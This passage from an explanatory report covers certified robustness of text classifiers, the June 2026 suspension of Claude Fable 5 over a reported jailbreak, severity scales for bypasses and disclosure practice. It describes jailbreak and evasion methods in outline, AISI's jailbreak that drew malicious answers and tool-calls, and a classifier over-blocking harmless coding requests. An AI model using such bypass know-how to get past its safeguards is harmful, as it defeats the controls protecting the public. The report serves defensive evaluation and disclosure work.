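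A better search narrows the gap by lowering the upper bound. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran three searches on 1,000 IMDB film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, using the same substitutes and constraints for each. TextFooler found evading versions of 71.4% of the reviews, a particle swarm attack 87.1%, and their own search, which keeps several candidates as beam search does, 89.9%. The upper bound on the share of robust reviews therefore fell from 28.6% to 10.1% for the same classifier.

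Yang and colleagues estimated that, for 90.7% of the IMDB reviews they sampled, more than nine in ten random versions kept the correct label. A search could usually find one of the rare versions that evaded detection, so random sampling would have given a very different impression of how robust the classifier was.

Proof methods can fail on texts that are in fact robust, so better methods narrow the gap by proving more of those texts robust. Checking every allowed version of a text closes the gap, if there are few enough versions to check. Yang and colleagues did this for a sample of IMDB reviews, allowing up to three changed words. They proved that BERT's decision withstood every allowed change on 61.5% of the reviews and found versions of the other 38.5% that changed it. Each proof took almost 1.8 hours on average. A 215-word review with five substitutes per word has about 204 million versions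 with exactly three changes and 54 billion with four. Yang and colleagues give no results for four changes on these reviews because the check took too long.

Interval bound propagation is much faster. It calculates, layer by layer, the range that each number in the network could take across all allowed versions of the text. If the whole range of the final score lies on the correct side of the threshold, no allowed version can evade the classifier. But the ranges also include combinations of values that no real text produces. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, point out that these errors accumulate with depth until the bounds are too loose to be informative for modern language models.

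### Turning a majority vote into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It builds a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote among the original classifier's decisions on many random variants of a text. The guarantee depends only on the vote shares, so the method works with any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains.

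Suppose a toy spam filter receives a 200-word advertisement. A program makes 4,000 variants of it, deleting each word with 90% probability, so about 20 words remain in each. The filter labels 3,800 of the variants (95%) as spam. The smoothed filter uses the majority label, so it classifies the advertisement as spam.

The 4,000 variants are only a sample of all possible ones, so the program calculates a lower confidence limit. With 95% confidence, the true vote share for spam is at least 94.4%.

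It then works out how far an attacker could lower that share. If the attacker replaces one word, the random deletion removes the new word from 90% of the variants, and those variants are the same as if nobody had touched the text. Only the other 10% can differ. Even if the filter changes its mind on all of them, the vote share for spam falls by just 10 percentage points. If the attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear from a share 0.9^r of the variants, so

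largest possible fall in the vote share = 1 − 0.9^r

Replacing five words can lower spam's share of the vote by at most 41.0 points, which leaves at least 53.4%. Replacing six could lower it by 46.9 points to 47.5%, which is below half. The certified radius, the largest number of edits that the decision provably withstands, is therefore five. Adding or deleting a word can't do more damage than replacing one, so the radius covers any mix of five additions, deletions and replacements.

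The deletion rate also limits how large the radius can be. Even if the filter labelled every variant spam, replacing seven words could lower the vote share by 52.2 points, so no text can have a radius above six. A deletion rate of 95% raises the limit to 13, but the filter then has to recognise a 200-word advertisement from about ten words.

An operator can instead change the number of votes needed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter's "unsafe" decisions with a threshold well below half. If the toy filter blocked any message with more than 20% of the votes for spam, the advertisement's radius would rise from five to 12, but the filter would also block more legitimate mail.

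### Certified text classifiers from 2020 to 2024

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied smoothing to synonym replacement. The attacker may replace every word in a text, but only with synonyms from a fixed list. To make a random variant, the program replaces each word with one drawn from that word's own, longer list of related words. When the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the program draws from the synonym's list instead, but the two lists largely overlap. If they share 90 of 100 words, the swap can affect at most 10% of the variants.

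For several words, the overlaps multiply. If three words have overlaps of 90%, 95% and 98% and the others overlap completely, the product is 83.8%, so the attacker can shift any vote share by at most 16.2 points. The text receives a certificate if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than twice that, because the attacker may lower the winner's share and raise the runner-up's by up to 16.2 points each.

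The length of the lists strongly affects certified accuracy, which is the share of texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate. The table shows results for a small neural classifier on IMDB reviews.

| Words per list | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

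Longer lists bring the two columns closer together, but they also fill the variants with words that have little to do with the original.

With BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.4%. Ye and colleagues contrast this with ordinary BERT, whose accuracy TextFooler cut from 91% to 20.1%. Smoothing made a large difference here, since 87.4% is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack and 20.1% is an upper bound on the ordinary one's. On Amazon reviews, the small classifier's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, but this beat the 14.0% achieved by the better of two interval methods.

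These certificates lapse if the attacker adds a single word. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to four operations: replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words. Each has its own kind of random noise. For insertions, the program adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the word embeddings, and the decision provably withstands any shift in the embeddings up to the size

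R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 95% and 5%, R is about 1.64σ.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for LSTM and BERT classifiers across news items and two kinds of review. They allow the attacker to combine operations. But Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, argue that the method covers only some of the texts within a given number of edits. They calculate that it gives no guarantee against even one arbitrary edit if the text is longer than two words.

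CERT-ED uses the random deletion described above, and its certificates cover any mix of added, deleted and replaced words. Its base classifier is RoBERTa, trained further on texts with most of their words missing.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
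| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The spam classifier performs almost as well with 90% of the words deleted, and its median radius is the highest possible at this deletion rate. A typical certificate covers more than 10³⁸ versions of an email, far more than any program could check one by one. Results are worse for film reviews, probably because a reviewer's verdict can depend on a few words that the deletion removes.

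The guarantee takes much more computation than ordinary classification, which runs the classifier once. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 variants to decide on a label and 4,000 to calculate the radius. Most of the variants are short, which reduces the computation, and their method is about three times as fast as RanMASK, an earlier method that masks words and so keeps the text at full length.

This slowness can also make a smoothed classifier look more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes per text and counted a timeout as a failure. On satirical news, every attempt by the Clare attack timed out. The reported accuracy under that attack, 93.2%, is therefore the same as the accuracy on unaltered texts and gives no tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

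### Certificates for language models

Later work has turned to large language models. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certified classifications by GPT-3.5 using only its answers. A language model first cuts each text to its most important words. The method then hides some of those words at random and fills the gaps with similar words, producing 1,000 variants. It groups the variants by meaning and counts GPT-3.5's votes only in the largest group.

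The average certified radius was 3.51 words on news items, compared with 2.78 for RanMASK, and 1.58 words on short film reviews, compared with 1.24. The program ran about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill the gaps. In separate tests with Vicuna, a small open model, accuracy on unaltered texts was 84.3% for news and 91.0% for film reviews.

These radii are not proven, however. The calculation requires the worst-case probability that the decision changes when an altered word is visible. Wang and colleagues instead use the winning label's vote share, assuming that two events are approximately independent. If that share is 60% in a two-way choice, their formula can certify a text when altered words are visible in up to 17% of the variants, although the safe limit is 10%.

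The proof also requires that the words filling the gaps do not depend on the hidden words, which is hard to reconcile with choosing synonyms for the hidden words. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, and one edit might change which words remain after shortening.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) has a more basic problem, which is that its theorem requires too small a lead. Let ρ be the share of variants in which no altered word is visible. By the argument used for synonyms, the winner's lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires only a lead above 1 − 2ρ. If half the variants show no altered word, the theorem would certify any majority, however small, even though the attacker could flip up to half of all the votes. The formula may be a misprint, but certificates that use it as printed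 guarantee nothing.

Filters for posts that combine text and images need a certificate that covers both together. Delattre and colleagues prove that certifying the text and the image separately is not enough, because an attacker can stay within each limit and still change the joint decision. They derive a joint certificate and test it on posts whose text and image are harmless separately but unsafe together.

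Kezins and colleagues tried to certify guard models without smoothing. They trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text, ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one, and recorded the internal representation it computed just before the final score. They treated these representations as points and drew boxes around them. A short formula finds the lowest score anywhere in a box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

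Every classifier failed the test, because its boxes included points that it would have classified as harmless. Kezins and colleagues could not turn those points back into text, and some may not correspond to any text, so the result neither proves that no attack exists nor demonstrates one. Even a pass would have given limited assurance, because in a trial with the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that they had held back when drawing it.

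### Limits of the guarantee

Even a correctly computed certificate from smoothing usually holds only with a stated probability, because it relies on a sample of variants. At a confidence level of 95%, up to 5% of the texts that are not robust could receive a certificate by chance. If 400 of 1,000 texts are not robust, up to 20 of them would receive false certificates on average. A stricter level reduces the certified radius only slightly, if at all. At 99.9%, the toy advertisement would still have a radius of five.

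The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. An operator who certifies the smoothed version and then runs the ordinary one to save computing time has no guarantee. An attack on the ordinary version also does not refute the certificate.

A certificate also guarantees only that the decision stays the same, even when it should change. Adding "not" to a short film review can reverse its meaning. If the classifier has a certificate for two arbitrary edits to that review, it will provably get the new version wrong. Certificates limited to synonyms largely avoid this problem, as long as the synonyms are accurate.

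Finally, each certificate covers changes to one particular text. A spammer who needs to get a specific advertisement through has to alter that text, but one who would accept any advertisement can write a new one that is very different from every certified message.

### Why free paraphrase is hard to certify

All these methods need a list of allowed changes or a maximum distance from the original text. Nobody has a comparable definition of "the same meaning in other words", and Kezins and colleagues describe finding a meaningful and workable neighbourhood around a text as an open problem. A program could accept or reject paraphrases by their similarity to the original, but its mistakes would carry over into the certificate.

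A guarantee that holds up to a fixed number of edits is hard to extend to paraphrases, because a paraphrase can change most of the words. For random deletion to withstand 100 replaced words, the deletion rate would have to be above 99.3%, which would leave fewer than two words of a typical email from the spam collection. A limit of 100 edits would also include many texts whose correct label is different.

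The random variants could also be a language model's paraphrases. The proof would then require a measure of how much the paraphrases of the original overlap with those of the attacker's version. A program can measure the overlap between two synonym lists by counting the words they share, but no such count is available for everything a language model might write. The overlap could also be close to zero.

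The argument for narrow certificates is that no future search can find an evading version within a valid certificate's limits, whereas a better search may break a classifier that has only withstood earlier ones. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an attack got a spam email past an ordinary classifier by inserting two words. The smoothed classifier had a certified radius of three on that email, so it was certain to withstand that attack and any other of the same size.

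How useful a certificate is depends on how much attackers need to change. The search by Yang and colleagues replaced an average of about 4.5 words when it fooled BERT on IMDB reviews, while the median certificate for such reviews in CERT-ED covers two. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's study added between 30 and 150 words, well beyond the six edits that a typical spam certificate covers. SAFER allows the attacker to replace every word at once, so its certificates rule out all attacks that keep to the listed synonyms, but they don't cover a spammer who adds words.

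## From a test result to a real-world threat

A search or a certificate can show only whether a text gets past a classifier. Someone who wants a language model's help with a crime also needs several other things to go right, and most tests of classifiers leave these out.

### The steps between evasion and harm

The table follows 1,000 people who try to misuse a toy assistant that has a filter. The numbers are invented.

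| Step | People left | Does a classifier test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Want the assistant's help | 1,000 | No |
| Get access to the deployed system | 500 | No |
| Get a request past the filter | 200 | Yes |
| Do so before losing their account | 100 | Rarely |
| Receive an answer that works | 25 | Only if someone checks the answers |
| Gain something that other tools don't offer | 10 | No |
| Can carry out the attack | 5 | No |

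If a better filter halved the number of people who get a request past it, and the share who succeed at each later step stayed the same, two or three people would succeed instead of five. If another assistant gave the same help to anyone who asked, nobody would gain anything by evading this filter. The steps also depend on one another. People skilled enough to evade a filter are probably better than average at using the answer, so multiplying separately measured averages would understate the risk.

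Account bans matter most for automated searches, which usually fail many times before they succeed. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats user monitoring as a safeguard in its own right, alongside classifiers. Suppose each flagged request has a 1% chance of getting the account closed. An attacker who needs 46 flagged requests, the median number of queries in the successful searches against PIGuard, has a 63% chance of keeping the account. One who needs 800, the most the search allowed, would lose about eight accounts. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, developed an automated attack on deployed classifiers, but it notes that the accounts it used were exempt from bans.

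Monitoring can also happen after the model has answered. It may then stop an attacker from continuing, but the attacker already has the answer.

An answer is usable if it is correct and complete enough to act on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that an attack may produce many answers, only some of which work. The attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones, which is the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

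The last two steps depend on conditions outside the system. A bypass adds little if a search engine or another model offers the same help, and it does no harm if the person using it can't act on what they get. Some people evidently can, since AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

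In June 2026, a dispute over these steps took a widely used model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, two versions of a model it describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. The company released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

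On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

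The government publicly gave only an outline of its reasons. A US official confirmed the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. The next day David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave more detail on X. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government had warned Anthropic that someone had jailbroken Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. The underlying worry was that the models' hacking abilities would reach people who shouldn't have them.

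Anthropic described the same events differently. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The statement does not mention any refusal to fix the bypass. Anthropic argued that if such a finding were generally grounds for recalling a model, nearly all new releases would halt.

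The partner was Amazon. The Wall Street Journal identified Amazon's researchers as the source, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), and Anthropic later confirmed this. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the researchers' report, so outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of it.

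On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

### Whether weaker models could do the same work

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of the finding. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

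If that is right, Amazon's researchers found a real failure of the safeguards, but an attacker could have got the same outputs elsewhere. That doesn't show what else the technique could have extracted from Fable 5. Researchers demonstrating a bypass may well choose an easy target, and weaker models would then match the result whether or not the technique also worked on hard targets. A more informative test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

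Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts each weaker model had or how much guidance it received. A flaw is easier to find when the tester already knows it exists and roughly where to look, so a model can succeed in a retest and still be unlikely to find the same flaw unaided.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the bypass being judged minor, since two of its products were unavailable while officials weighed the evidence. Some outside commentators also considered it minor. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, called it minor at most but acknowledged knowing very little about the specifics. CNAS still described the severity as contested four days before the government lifted the controls.

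Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this verdict to Anthropic and quotes nobody at CAISI. Even if accurate, the verdict is about how hard the safeguards are to get past, not what an attacker would gain by doing so.

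### Narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass that works for one kind of request is much less useful than one that works for nearly all of them, because a serious attack usually involves several different tasks. Anthropic distinguishes three levels of bypass. A minor bypass gets the model to answer requests that the classifier blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a class of them.

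The minor category exists because Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a toy filter scores requests from 0 to 10, every dangerous request scores at least 7, and the operator blocks everything that scores 4 or more. A trick that lowers every score by 2 lets through requests that originally scored at least 4 but below 6, none of which are dangerous. A trick that lowers every score by 4 also lets through dangerous requests that originally scored below 8.

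A real bypass need not shift all scores equally. It might lower one dangerous request's score far below the threshold and leave the others unchanged. The margin also works only if the classifier gives dangerous requests high scores without the bypass. Still, the margin explains how a bypass can get requests past a classifier without enabling anything the classifier was built to prevent. Anthropic places every bypass of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June in this minor category.

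AISI's description of its own findings on Fable 5 makes that harder to accept. On 9 June, the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads its red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote on X that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that within a few hours "we developed a jailbreak that extracted malicious responses to single-turn question-answering". After two more days, the team had extended it to "sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls", in which the model took harmful actions with software tools.

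Davies worded his post carefully, giving the time spent, separating single answers from sequences of actions, and writing "sometimes" where the attack was unreliable. He did not claim a universal bypass, so his post is consistent with Anthropic's statement three days later that no tester had found one. But Anthropic also said in that statement that the bypasses disclosed to it had produced either harmless responses or minor findings with no help specific to Mythos. Both descriptions can be true if the malicious responses contained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but Davies doesn't say whether they did. It is less clear how those responses fit a category that Anthropic describes as very unlikely to be harmful.

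The post also gives no success rate, number of requests or query count, and hours of work are a poor substitute for these. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and that testers spent over 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defence in January without finding one. The six-hour figure comes from a specialist team, and we can't work out from the 1,700-hour total how long such a team would have needed against Anthropic's defence.

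Testers also define "universal" differently. CNAS uses the word for text that gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

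FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, and ran them against four models.

| Model | Universal bypasses found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

The same attacks produced clearly different results across the models, so this is better evidence of their relative strength than each developer's comparison with its own previous model. Unlike the top two costs, the bottom two are only lower bounds. This search would have to spend more than $14,200 to succeed, but a different search might succeed for much less. Even for further random attacks of the same kind, 1,000 independent failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%. AI Frontiers reports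 that someone has found a universal bypass of GPT-5.6 Sol and used it to get help with cyberattacks.

### What the figure of over 99% measures

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but does not say how many cases it tested or how much they varied.

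The developers knew the technique when they trained the classifier, so this is the most favourable kind of static test. It shows that they fixed the reported problem. Suppose 20 techniques get past a toy filter, and the operator retrains it until it blocks one of them 99% of the time. An attacker who knows any of the others can carry on as before, and the 99% figure doesn't show how many others there are. The test also doesn't show how the classifier would fare if an attacker adapted the reported technique to it. PIGuard, for example, did far worse against adaptive search than against a fixed attack.

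Even with the reported technique, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually get through. Anthropic adds that the model's output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This claim concerns a later step, whether an attacker can use the output, and it may matter more than the percentage.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improved blocking came from recognising the technique rather than from blocking more requests of every kind. Users had already complained about excessive blocking before the suspension, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes.

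When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. In arguing that the finding was harmless, Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. If Opus 4.8 answers the redirected requests, blocking the technique in over 99% of cases hardly changes what the user can obtain, so that figure doesn't measure how much danger the new classifier removed.

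### Rating the severity of a bypass

The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale on which to place the Amazon finding. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June and published a draft in July, after discussions with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for;
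- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The total gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it for a narrow bypass that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, since one such answer could do great damage. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding stays at level 0.

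Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, assuming no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A model that does the same thing today gets a zero, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. The framework scores four qualities from 0 to 3. They are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's scale, and capability gain again has the most weight. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but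 could not confirm that Anthropic helped to write the Forum's.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain and be rated level 0, however easy the technique was to find and use. The rating therefore depends on one comparison, and in the Fable 5 case the company whose product was under restriction made it. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency take over this work. They would reproduce a reported bypass and variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry. Trying variants would also show whether a fix such as the new classifier works against more than the exact technique in the report.

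CNAS suggests slightly different axes. One of them, depth, measures whether a bypass works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task with tools, the distinction Davies drew in his post. None of the three proposals has an axis for the chance that monitoring would catch the attacker, although Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied partly on monitoring. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and study bypasses, and it aims to make universal ones hard to produce and quick to shut down. A technique that needs thousands of flagged requests and one that needs a single unremarkable request could receive similar scores, though an attacker using the first is much more likely to lose access.

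Measuring gain against existing tools also makes each rating depend on how well other companies protect their models. If a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 costs $58 and gives the same help, a new bypass of Fable 5 adds little and should score low. But if several equally capable models were all poorly protected, each bypass would score zero because the others exist, even though attackers would have far more help than before any of these models came out.

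## Publishing an evaluation without publishing an attack

Researchers who find a weakness in a filter have to decide how much to publish. Any severity rating for a bypass depends on the test used to find it. Outsiders can check that test only if they know how the researchers ran it, but some of those details would also help an attacker.

### Finding, evidence and procedure

A finding is a claim about how often a defence fails and under what conditions. Evidence lets other people check the finding, and a procedure lets them repeat the attack.

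Suppose a researcher discovers twelve words that help spam get past a toy filter when added to a message. The finding might be that 40% of blocked messages pass once the words are added. The evidence might be a table of the filter's scores before and after. The procedure is the list of words, or the search program that found them. The program is more useful to an attacker in the long run than the list, because it may also work on the next version of the filter.

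The word list would also be the best evidence, since anyone could add the words to a message and see whether it passes. A researcher who withholds the list can still publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from it. If the list comes out later, the hash will prove that the researcher had it when the hash was published, but not that it worked.

A paper that leaves out its code but explains every step of an attack may give readers nearly as much as the code would. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into runnable programs, and acknowledges that this helps misuse as well as research.

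### A sample report

This report concerns an invented filter for abusive messages.

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Target | Version 2.3, threshold 0.80, tested 3–7 March |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Knows the filter's purpose; label-only feedback; no account bans |
| Allowed changes | Any rewording in English that keeps the message abusive |
| Search and budget | A language model rewrites the message after each refusal; 100 queries per message, one search each |
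| Sample | 200 abusive messages, chosen at random from those the filter blocks unaltered |
| Success rule | The filter passes a version that at least two of three raters consider abusive |
| Result | 50 of 200 messages (25%; 95% interval 19% to 31%) |
| Judge errors | An automatic judge reported 62 successes, and raters rejected 12; raters found 3 abusive texts among 60 passing versions that the judge had rejected |
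| False alarms | 10 of 1,000 harmless messages blocked (1.0%; 95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%) |
| Not tested | Other languages, score feedback, longer searches, later versions |

A reader needs every row to judge the claim. Without the budget and version number, a reader couldn't tell whether the 25% came from one attempt per message or a thousand, or whether an update had since fixed the problem. The automatic judge alone would have given a success rate of 31%. The false-alarm rate matters because a filter could reduce the attack success rate to zero by blocking everything. The interval for the main result reflects only the choice of messages, not variation between runs, because the search was run only once per message.

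The report omits the 50 messages that evaded detection, the search code and the instructions to the language model. This material mainly helps an attacker, who could copy the messages or run the search on new ones. Readers don't need it to understand the claim or compare it with others, but to confirm the claim they need either the material or the word of someone who has checked it.

Some details are useful to both the operator and abusive users. If the report added that most of the evading messages were sarcastic, the operator could send sarcastic messages to human moderators, but abusive users would also know what to try.

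### The case for open methods

In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated attack, but argue that not publishing it would be more dangerous, because without capable public tools, researchers and companies risk deploying defences that only appear robust. Their results support this, since most of the twelve defences they broke had seemed almost unbeatable when their developers tested them.

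The need to test new filters is a stronger argument for publishing search methods than for publishing attack texts. A developer with a new filter needs a search that can adapt to it, and a list of old attack texts provides only a static test. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to make new defences easy for others to attack by releasing the code and providing a simple way to query the system.

Open methods also let other researchers find mistakes. Morris and colleagues were able to rerun TextFooler with stricter constraints, which showed how much the attack's success had depended on loose ones.

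*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) announces the unrestricted release of attack code and trained models. It withholds the prompts the models generated because using them takes no skill or computing power. This keeps the prompts from people who can't run a model, but anyone who can run the released models could presumably generate similar prompts.

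Another common argument is that attackers already have what a paper would give them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to defend JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that includes a collection of jailbreaks, noting that the code for most such attacks is already public. The benchmark's developers still shared their material with leading AI companies before releasing it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks, argues that a clear overview helps defenders more than it helps adversaries who would read dozens of papers anyway. The survey describes how the attacks work but leaves out prompts and code. The argument is convincing for old attacks, but a new search on a live filter may find an attack that nobody has published.

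### The case for withholding

If researchers publish an attack on a live filter, anyone can use it until the operator fixes the weakness, which may take a long time. Retraining the filter on the reported texts may stop little more than those texts. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack on several commercial models that the researchers reported privately in May 2026. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on. The researchers also wrote to safety researchers whose addresses were on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. They held back their findings to give the companies time, noting that such attacks are "inherently complex to fix".

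Attacks can also transfer between systems. Paraphrases that fooled one detector of machine-written text usually fooled others too. If a researcher publishes an attack as soon as one developer has fixed its system, users of the other systems remain exposed.

The possible harm matters most. If a single usable answer could contribute to an attack that kills many people, even a small chance of that outweighs a great deal of convenience for researchers.

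But keeping a bypass secret also has risks, which grow with time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone else discovers the same bypass. The chance that someone has found it after six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If that person is malicious, the people who rely on the filter are exposed and don't know they need other precautions.

Researchers don't always apply the case for withholding consistently. *ADVERSA* (2026) names the general strategies that got past commercial models but withholds the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. Developers received no advance notice, on the grounds that the strategies were already widely known. If the exact wording is useful enough to attackers that it should be withheld, the developers could probably have used it to test their safeguards.

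### Three kinds of target

How much to publish depends on who would be harmed by an attack and who would be harmed by not knowing about it.

| | Research classifier of film reviews | Commercial detector of machine-written text | Filter against weapons assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the attack spreads | Almost none | More undetected machine text | Possibly many deaths |
| Harm if the weakness stays secret | Other researchers build on a flawed defence | Schools keep trusting the detector | The public overestimates the model's safety |
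| What to publish | Everything | Finding, evidence and method, after short notice | Finding and summary figures |
| Who can check the result | Anyone | Anyone with access to the detector | The developer, governments and vetted testers |

For the research classifier, the case for publishing everything is nearly conclusive, unless the same attack also works on a deployed system.

The case of the commercial detector is less clear-cut, but the arguments favour openness. Schools need to know about the weakness soon, because easy evasion raises the share of flagged students who are innocent. Withholding the method would do little to prevent evasion, because attackers can already use a downloaded detector to steer a paraphraser. Researchers could reasonably, however, delay the release of a trained, ready-to-use rewriter or share it only with other researchers.

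The arguments for and against publishing a bypass are both strongest for a weapons filter. Publication could help someone build a weapon, but the public also has the most at stake in knowing whether the filter works. A transcript that proves the bypass worked may contain the harmful answer, so most people have to rely on someone else to check the result.

### Private reporting and delayed release

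In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the developer a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has organised such disclosures for conventional software since 1988.

Private reports can lead to quick repairs. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the attack combined conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, so the case doesn't show that developers can fix a classifier's blind spots as quickly.

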